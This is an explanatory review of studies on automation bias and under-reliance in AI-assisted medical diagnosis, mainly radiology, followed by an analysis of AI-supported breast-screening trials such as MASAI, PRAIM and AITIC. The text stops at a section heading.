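*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest drop in accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from clearly normal to almost certainly cancer and guides what happens next. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the AI didn't exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave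 the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct grade 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

At those rates, an inexperienced radiologist would grade about 62% of the 40 test mammograms correctly and a very experienced one about 71%. Someone who copied every AI suggestion would grade 70% correctly.

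But the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists overstates the harm. The trade site Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not measure how accurately radiologists read without AI, and the correct suggestions presumably raised accuracy above its usual level. A wrong grade also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer, because two neighbouring grades may differ only in how soon the patient should come back.

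In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists looked at the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. They worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, each X-ray came with an invented AI verdict of "Normal" or "Abnormal", which was wrong for 12 patients.

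Four of those 12 had cancer and received a false "Normal". The radiologists failed to follow up 2.7% of these cancers without AI, and up to 33.0% with the false verdict. The other eight had no cancer and received a false "Abnormal", which raised unnecessary follow-up from 51.4% to up to 86.0%. The analysis covers only five radiologists, leaving out a sixth who saw through the cover story, so the figures for missed cancers are based on 20 readings per session. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the 95% confidence intervals for 2.7% and 33.0% don't overlap.

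*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) examined how a commercial AI system's real mistakes affected people reading mammograms. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with the system, which marked suspicious regions and scored each from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system had missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Bernstein and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment with earlier detection software, in which 21% of readers who used the software recognised cancers that it had missed, compared with 46% of readers without it.

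Eye-tracking cameras recorded where Taib's readers looked. On the missed cancers, their eyes settled on a point 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a difference of less than one look over a 25-second reading. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole loss, so some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

A change in how people search isn't necessarily harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI spent more time on suspicious areas of the breast and less on the rest, and they detected cancer more accurately. Searching this way saves effort when the AI marks the right areas, but it is dangerous when a cancer lies outside the marked areas.

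In Taib's study, wrong marks did less harm than missing ones. On 14 cancer-free mammograms that the system had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The scores the system gave its marks may explain the increase. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of the normal mammograms, on which the system had placed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it as suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did with AI. A score of 35 out of 100 may have reassured readers who were already worried about the same spot.

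All the readers worked without AI first, so the results could also reflect a change in their habits between rounds. If they had become less inclined to call women back by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The eye-tracking gives some reason to doubt this. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers' gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, whereas a general change of habit would probably have appeared on the other cases too.

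Wrong marks can still mislead people who lack the knowledge to reject them. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans. On half of the scans, a commercial tool had wrongly marked at least one spot as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Without the tool, the three least experienced radiologists were certain that 63% of these spots were harmless. With it, that figure fell to 23%, and the number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended rose from nine to 21. The three most experienced radiologists were certain that 63% of the spots were harmless, with or without the tool.

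The same tool also helped the beginners most. They found every aneurysm with it and 69% without it, and the nine readers as a group worked about a quarter faster with it. But Kim and colleagues chose scans that the tool had marked, rightly or wrongly, so the study could not measure what readers do when the tool misses an aneurysm.

### Faulty advice from a chatbot

A radiologist can check an AI's mark on an image by looking at the spot again. But in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch.

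*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

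Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians offered the unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered the faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over six cases, and the faulty advice contained errors in only three of them. If it did not lower scores on the other three, it lowered scores on the cases with errors by an average of about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, which suggests that the effect on those who read the faulty advice was larger.

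The course evidently did not make the physicians immune to wrong AI suggestions. But everyone in the trial had taken it, so we can't tell whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Doctors may therefore not be deferring to machines in particular.

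A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, seems to have found the opposite problem. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, half with GPT-4 and half without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from a model that scored much higher than they did. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed right answers that contradicted their first impression.

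### A more accurate AI that did not help

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, investigated how this kind of gain gets lost. Professional radiologists, 227 of them according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), judged chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, and with and without contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have. The contextual information made them more accurate on average, but the AI's estimates did not.

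The AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Moehring points out that at least those radiologists should have improved if they had just followed it. The radiologists' own estimates moved towards the AI's when they saw them, so they were not ignoring it. The average combined two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's estimate made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident, especially when it was confident that a patient did not have a condition, but less accurate than having no AI at all when it was uncertain.

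Agarwal and colleagues trace the result to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Amin and colleagues built the second error, which economists call correlation neglect, into their model. People also made this error in earlier experiments outside medicine when they combined information from several sources.

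### How one doctor can trust an AI too much and too little

An example shows how the two errors interact. Suppose one in ten patients sent for a chest X-ray has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. On the first patient's X-ray, the radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. This raises the odds to 4 to 9, a 31% chance. The AI's estimate is based only on the same shadow, so it adds no information and the correct estimate is still 31%.

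She sees nothing on the second patient's X-ray that makes pneumonia more or less likely. The AI has detected a pattern that is too subtle for her to notice and 16 times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. The odds of pneumonia should rise to 16 to 9, a 64% chance.

Now suppose she makes both errors. She treats the AI's evidence as new every time, and she counts it at half strength, which reduces each factor to its square root (16 becomes 4, and 4 becomes 2). She puts the odds of pneumonia at 8 to 9, or 47%, for the first patient and 4 to 9, or 31%, for the second. If she treats everyone above 40%, she gives the first patient drugs that the evidence doesn't justify and sends home the second, who more likely than not has pneumonia.

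| Weight she gives the AI | First patient (right answer: 31%) | Second patient (right answer: 64%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 10% |
| Half | 47% | 31% |
| Full | 64% | 64% |

She would get the first patient right by ignoring the AI and the second by trusting it completely, but no fixed level of trust is right for both. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) makes the general argument mathematically. A person who trusts an AI more gains more from its new information but also loses more from double counting what they both know. When an AI adds little that the person doesn't already know, encouraging people to trust it less than its accuracy warrants can improve their decisions, even though they still double count.

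The example also suggests why uncertain estimates did harm in the radiology experiment while confident ones helped. If a lung looks clear to the radiologist and the AI's estimate agrees, counting the evidence twice makes her more certain but doesn't change her decision. In a doubtful case like the first patient's, double counting can change whether she watches or treats.

The findings of the experiments with wrong advice and of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues can therefore both be true of doctors. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 cases, and the AI is right in 70. If the doctor accepts the AI's answer half the time, without being able to tell when it is right, she accepts 15 wrong answers and rejects 35 right ones. Researchers who looked only at the AI's errors would find that she followed half of them, and would call this automation bias. Researchers who compared her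 accuracy with the AI's would call the same behaviour under-reliance. Telling her to be more suspicious of the AI would lower her overall accuracy.

It is less clear how widely doctors underweight AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compared the radiologists' data with a separate experiment in which the AI gave a recommendation instead of a probability. People gave the AI too little weight in both, so difficulty with percentages doesn't seem to explain the neglect. But these radiologists saw a real AI's advice, most of it presumably sound, and had no particular reason to think it infallible, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

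### Deciding before seeing the AI

If doctors make mistakes because the AI's answer shapes what they see, one remedy is to make them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call such techniques cognitive forcing. Experiments on doctors give conflicting evidence about whether committing first works.

In a study of skin diagnosis published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that a language model's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even then. But participants, including physicians, deferred to the AI more if they saw its answer before forming their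 own, particularly when the answer came with an explanation.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested the remedy on an AI that became less accurate during the experiment. The researchers asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened and recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could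 then change theirs.

The experiment showed no benefit from deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who had decided first scored 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while those who had seen the AI first scored 65%. The 12.5-point gap between the groups is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance and is not good evidence that deciding first does harm.

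The initial answers of participants who decided first did not become less accurate as the AI deteriorated. From the second block onwards, participants' final answers were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than these unassisted answers, so those who decided first were abandoning correct answers they had already written down. They also lost confidence in their initial answers faster than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Deciding first may add to that doubt because it shows a doctor every disagreement, and someone who believes the AI is nearly always right will take each one as a sign of their own mistake.

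Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a set of experiments from July 2026, likewise found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

The two studies conflict partly because they measured different things. The skin study measured how much people deferred to the AI, and a doctor who defers less will reject good advice as well as bad. The heart study measured accuracy with an AI that was sometimes worse than no AI. Its participants also rated their own skill with heart sounds as middling, and nearly half had no professional experience. Deciding first probably helps doctors more when they have good reason to stand by their first answer. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that doctors who keep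 making their own diagnoses may keep their skills, though their experiment was too short to test this.

### Changing what the doctor sees

A hospital could instead try a nudge, a small change in presentation that leaves the doctor free to decide either way. Bernstein and colleagues tested two in their chest X-ray experiment. In one session, the invented AI drew a box around the suspicious area on every X-ray it labelled "Abnormal". Radiologists then missed 20.7% of the cancers that the AI had wrongly labelled "Normal", compared with 33.0% without boxes. Those cancers had no box in either session, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on the other X-rays, leaving the radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. However, the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time, so practice may explain some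 of the improvement.

Boxes helped less with false alarms. Radiologists ordered unnecessary follow-up for 80.5% of the patients with a false "Abnormal" when boxes were shown and 86.0% when they weren't, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing radiologists where the supposed problem is doesn't seem to be enough to make them reject it.

In the other nudge, radiologists believed that the hospital would delete the AI's result instead of keeping it in the patient's record. Unnecessary follow-up fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, a small but statistically significant drop. The likely reason is that a doctor who wrongly overrides a recorded warning leaves evidence for a lawsuit. Similarly, two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the tool's aneurysm findings even when they doubted them.

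These results complicate one of Dratsch's proposed remedies. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch argued that automation bias decreases when people feel accountable for their own decisions. That may be true if a hospital holds doctors responsible for being right, but if doctors expect to be held responsible only when they disagree with the software, accountability gives them a reason to agree with it.

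Dratsch also proposed showing the probability of each output, so that doctors could tell a confident suggestion from a guess. The scores on Taib's mammograms may have helped in this way. But the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues already saw probabilities, and it was the uncertain ones that made them perform worse. A doctor can use a displayed probability to judge how far to trust the AI, but not to work out how much of the AI's evidence she has already counted, which was the problem with the first patient's case in the pneumonia example.

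Moehring suggests either training doctors to reason about probabilities, which he concedes is hard, or training the AI to concentrate on information the doctor is not already using. Such an AI might be less accurate on its own but more useful to a doctor, because she could add its evidence to her own without counting anything twice.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct the two errors, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The AI would decide the cases in which it is confident, and a radiologist would read the rest without seeing its estimate. This would avoid both the wasted advice and the double counting, but nobody would be there to notice if the AI started to fail on the cases it decided alone.

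### Do errors in the laboratory exaggerate the danger?

Sánchez objects that the fictitious AI in Dratsch's study was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the doctors' answers had no consequences.

The objection is right about the total harm, and Taib's figures show roughly how much difference it makes. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in that test set, or 35%. Losing 32 percentage points of sensitivity on 35% of cancers would lower a reader's overall sensitivity by about 11 points, before counting any gains on cancers the AI marked correctly. If a clinical system missed 10% of cancers and readers reacted the same way, the loss would be about 3 points, and readers would break even if the AI's marks helped them find an extra 3.6% of the other cancers. In Kim's study, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% across all readers, although half the scans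 carried a wrong mark. Sánchez concludes from randomised trials of breast screening and colonoscopy that AI improves detection overall.

But when an AI makes fewer errors, doctors may be more likely to follow each one. In the flight simulations by Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored a machine poorly once its reliability had been constant for a while, and a radiologist who has agreed with an AI a thousand times has more reason to relax than one who started using it an hour ago. Experiments with frequent errors might therefore overstate the total harm and understate how readily doctors follow each wrong suggestion. However, the heart-sound experiment suggests that frequent errors don't make people as wary as one might expect, since most participants failed to notice even an AI that was always wrong.

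How often doctors follow bad advice also varies a good deal between experiments. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. Case difficulty, the form of the advice and the doctors' experience could all contribute to the variation, and no single laboratory figure can represent clinical practice.

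Evidence from hospitals doesn't have the artificial error rate, but it is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* studies a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Disagreement between the radiologists and the tool fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned when the tool was right, or they may have stopped questioning it. In cases where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the tool had not, both agreed on 54% of follow-up scans that there was no clot. The radiologists may often have been wrong to override the tool, or they may have been right and treatment had cleared the clot before the second scan.

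A tool's average error rate also offers little protection if the tool changes. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of images representative of its own patients. Schlicker and colleagues also want hospitals and developers to share the job of watching for malfunctions, because they can track results across thousands of patients, while a doctor sees one at a time, usually in a hurry.

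## Breast screening: who reads which mammogram

Screening programmes X-ray healthy women's breasts every few years to find cancer before it causes symptoms. Fewer than one mammogram in 100 shows signs of cancer, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on images with nothing to find. Many European programmes still have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, because two readers miss fewer cancers than one. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that this doubles the work when radiologists are already scarce.

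Dratsch, Taib and their colleagues showed in the laboratory that wrong or missing AI marks can cause radiologists to make errors. Trials in working clinics test whether the help from AI outweighs this harm. They differ mainly in which mammograms a person still reads.

### Computer-aided detection in the United States

Long before modern AI, computer-aided detection (CAD) software marked spots on mammograms that might be tumours or clusters of calcium specks, and the radiologist took a second look at each one. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so CAD was expected to provide some of the benefit of a second reader without the expense of paying one. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, was paying for it by 2002, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.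 By 2008, clinics were using it on 74% of mammograms.

CAD looked useful in experiments on old mammograms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had developed cancer after a screening that found nothing. The radiologists identified 32% of these cancers without CAD and 42% with it, but they also recalled more of the healthy women for further tests (24% instead of 17%). A quarter of the women in the experiment had cancer. In a clinic where five women in 1,000 have it, the same percentages would mean about 140 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer found. The software placed an average of 2.8 marks per woman, so a radiologist who screened 1,000 women there would have to look at about 2,800 marks, although only about five of the women would have cancer.

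CAD performed poorly in routine use. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied American clinics between 1998 and 2002, some of which adopted CAD during that time. In the clinics that adopted it, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, biopsies rose by about a fifth, and overall accuracy fell. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that could have been chance. A 2011 study also found more recalls, with no gain in sensitivity and no sign that CAD caught invasive cancers at an earlier stage.

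Supporters could reply that clinics were still learning and the software was still crude. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, expected CAD to become more important if its designers attended to some neglected problems. But Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined more than 600,000 mammograms from 2003 to 2009 and found no benefit. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD missed more cancers with it. Automation bias would produce this result if radiologists had come to treat unmarked images as clean, but the clinics may also have used CAD on different kinds of patients.

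### Three ways to share out the reading

Newer systems learn from very large numbers of mammograms, and programmes use their scores to decide how much human attention each mammogram gets.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 105,900 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Software called Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the women in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

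Germany's PRAIM study, reported by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, kept two radiologists reading each mammogram. The software labelled the least suspicious mammograms, nearly 60% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing until the radiologist had read the images. If the radiologist judged them clear, a "safety net" alert outlined the suspicious region, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision. On the remaining mammograms, the software gave no help. If either radiologist suspected cancer, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman.

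Spain's AITIC trial tested a workflow in which software alone read most mammograms. The software, the same version of Transpara as in MASAI, classed any mammogram it scored from 1 to 7 as normal. Two radiologists read the rest with its help. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that all 31,301 women's mammograms also had ordinary double reading, so the trial compared both workflows on the same women.

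The table gives each AI workflow's result first, then the result of double reading without AI. The MASAI figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

| | MASAI | PRAIM | AITIC |
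|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the number of readings | −44% | None (both readers stayed) | −64% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 v 5.0 | 6.7 v 5.7 | 7.3 v 6.3 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 21 v 19 | 37 v 38 | 55 v 48 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 30% v 26% | 18% v 15% | 13% v 13% |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% v 73.8% | Awaiting follow-up | Awaiting follow-up |
| Specificity | 98.5% v 98.5% | About 96.9% v 96.7% | About 95.2% v 95.8% |

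The approximate specificities can be calculated from the recall and detection rates. Measuring sensitivity requires a count of the cancers that screening missed, which takes years to collect. In AITIC, the two workflows found 252 cancers between them. The AI workflow found 90% of these and double reading found 79%. Both percentages overstate sensitivity because they leave out cancers that both workflows missed.

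### Interval cancers in MASAI

A screening programme can find more cancers without helping anyone if the extra ones would never have caused harm. The MASAI researchers therefore chose interval cancers, rather than the number of cancers found, as their main outcome. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are typically more aggressive than other breast cancers.

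The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported this as 12% fewer interval cancers, which correctly describes the two groups but doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether a programme could cut reading by almost half without missing many more cancers. The researchers decided in advance to tolerate an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than under double reading. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole confidence interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the non-inferiority criterion. But it also includes 1, which would mean no difference, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to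 an 18% rise. In absolute terms, the AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

The researchers acknowledge that the study was "not powered to show superiority", in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging. If AI lowers the interval cancer rate from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive subtype (43 against 59). These differences all favour AI, but each is small enough to be due to chance.

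The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but it also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 (80.5%) for the AI group and 262 out of 355 (73.8%) for the control group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About 70% of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not those cancers would have caused symptoms before the next round.

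Non-inferiority may be enough for a health service that is short of radiologists. The programme needed 44% less reading, recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers.

### PRAIM's safety net

The safety net is a second check of the kind described at the start. In the AI group, 3,959 mammograms scored high enough for an alert, but radiologists had already called many of them suspicious, so the alert appeared for only 2,233, fewer than 1% of all mammograms. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a much better use of radiologists' attention than CAD's 2.8 marks per woman.

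Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Some of those women may have had cancer, and rejecting their alerts would then have been under-reliance on the AI. Two or three years of follow-up should show how many had it.

The "normal" label works differently, because the radiologist sees it before opening the images. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that it may reduce unnecessary recalls by exploiting automation bias. It may also lead radiologists to miss cancers. In the study's AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that the software rated normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where radiologists read without the software, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, and radiologists may have used the software on easier cases. But if the label caused the whole difference, it led radiologists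 to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 that the safety net recovered.

Finding those 20 cancers also took 1,905 recalls, about 95 per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The number of readings would have fallen by 57%.

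All of PRAIM's comparisons depend on a statistical correction, because radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, often after seeing the software's label. Some read all the mammograms labelled "normal" in the AI software and then switched to their usual program, which had a better zoom and made it easier to share notes with colleagues. Before correction, the AI group had higher rates per 1,000 of both detection (6.4 against 6.0) and recall (44.5 against 38.4). The researchers then reweighted the data to account for the label and the pair of readers, which more than doubled the gain in detection (6.7 against 5.7) and made the AI group's recall rate slightly lower than the other group's (37.4 against 38.3). The team, which included staff of the software's maker, Vara, tested the method on simulated data and with a placebo analysis and found no remaining bias. Randomisation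 would still have been more convincing, especially about recalls.

### Mammograms that nobody reads

AITIC tested in practice something close to what PRAIM only calculated. In the AI workflow, 19,917 mammograms went unread. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, 11 of them came from women in whom double reading found cancer. These women were diagnosed because double reading ran in parallel, but a programme that used only the AI workflow would have given them normal results.

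That is one missed cancer for about every 1,800 unread mammograms, or every 3,600 readings saved. A reading takes 30 to 60 seconds, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, so radiologists would have had to spend 30 to 60 hours reading to find each of the 11 cancers. The unread mammograms probably contained more than 11, since the double readers will have missed some too.

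The AI workflow also missed 13 cancers in mammograms that radiologists did read, bringing its total to 24, and found 54 that double reading missed. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a page by ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of Transpara, compares only the other 11 missed cancers with the 54. The fair comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours the AI workflow by a wide margin.

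The AI workflow improved detection mainly in women who had ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, finding 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalling 1.3 more women per 100. Detection hardly changed in women who had digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a layered, roughly three-dimensional picture from several X-rays. Nine of the 11 lost cancers were in this group.

AITIC failed its test on recalls. The researchers had set a margin of 5% for the relative increase, but recalls rose by 14.8%, from 4.8% of women to 5.5%. That was roughly 220 more recalls for 30 more cancers detected, or about seven extra recalls per extra cancer, compared with about one in MASAI. Local rules may explain part of the difference. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* describes the Córdoba programme that ran AITIC, where either reader can recall a woman without discussing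 it with the other. In Germany, a consensus conference can stop a recall that only one reader wants.

A different system or a stricter threshold might miss fewer cancers. Yao and Chae discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations, which estimated that AI triage could remove about 70% of human readings and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In AITIC, by comparison, the unread cancers were 5.6% of those that double reading found. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither Transpara's US clearance nor its European certificate covers leaving mammograms unread, so clinics can't currently adopt AITIC's workflow as an approved use.

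### Triage or marks?

MASAI changed several things at once. Most mammograms had one reader instead of two, readers saw the AI's marks, and they knew each woman's risk score before they decided. Removing a reader can't alone uncover more cancers, so the extra cancers must have come from the marks, the scores or closer attention to the mammograms that scored 10. A third group with triage but no marks would have helped separate these explanations, but the trial had only two groups.

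Trials of other arrangements give some indirect evidence. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews AI-STREAM, a Korean study in a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. The study added AI marks without changing the number of readers, and detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 with no significant change in recalls. In ScreenTrustCAD, which the same review covers, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and detection rose by only 4%, with a confidence interval from no change to 9%. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists in that trial did not see the AI's results while reading. In PRAIM, the 204 cancers found through the safety net amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, which is most of the corrected gain of 1.0.

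Marks and alerts seem to account for most of the extra cancers detected, and triage for the time saved. But these trials were run in different countries with different software, and according to the review, its own pooled estimate should not be used because the trials were designed to answer different questions. Results with CAD also show that marks don't help if most of them are wrong.

### Scores and enriched lists change how readers judge

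Triage changes the mix of cases radiologists read, which can change how readily they call a mammogram suspicious. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested this in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, using a reading list with far more cancers than usual. The list contained old mammograms from 379 women who had cancer or developed it within two years and 379 who stayed healthy. The radiologists who had originally screened these women caught 61% of the cancers, with a specificity of 98%. Three radiologists who read the list without knowing how many cancers it contained caught 81%, but their specificity was 67%.

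Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unconsciously lowered their threshold for suspicion. But the comparison exaggerates the effect, because the new readers had no earlier mammograms or record of symptoms to consult, and their recalls had no consequences for real women.

Six weeks later, the same radiologists read the list again with an AI system's scores and marks. The system used a threshold suited to ordinary screening, and on its own it had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%. The radiologists' results moved closer to the system's, with sensitivity falling to 75% and specificity rising to 86%. In their individual readings, they changed 168 assessments from suspicious to clear and only six from clear to suspicious. Of the 168, 57 were cancers. In ordinary screening, where nearly all suspicious-looking mammograms turn out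 to be harmless, a much larger share of these changes would have been right. But the experiment suggests that whoever sets the software's threshold also influences how readily radiologists judge a mammogram suspicious.

The lists in the Spanish trial were enriched too, though much less. In the AI workflow, AITIC's radiologists found cancer in one in 50 of the mammograms they read. Among all the women, about one in 125 had a cancer that at least one of the two workflows found. The software cleared nearly two thirds of the women, yet from the rest the radiologists recalled about 15% more women than double reading recalled from the whole group. The software's marks may have revealed more suspicious spots, or the radiologists may have become readier to act because they knew that every woman on the list had a high score. AITIC can't separate these two effects.

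The opposite could happen in MASAI's larger group, the mammograms that scored 1 to 9. A radiologist who reads only these sees cancer less often than before, and the prevalence effect predicts that they will miss a larger share of the cancers. These mammograms also have no second reader.

### How many of the extra cancers matter

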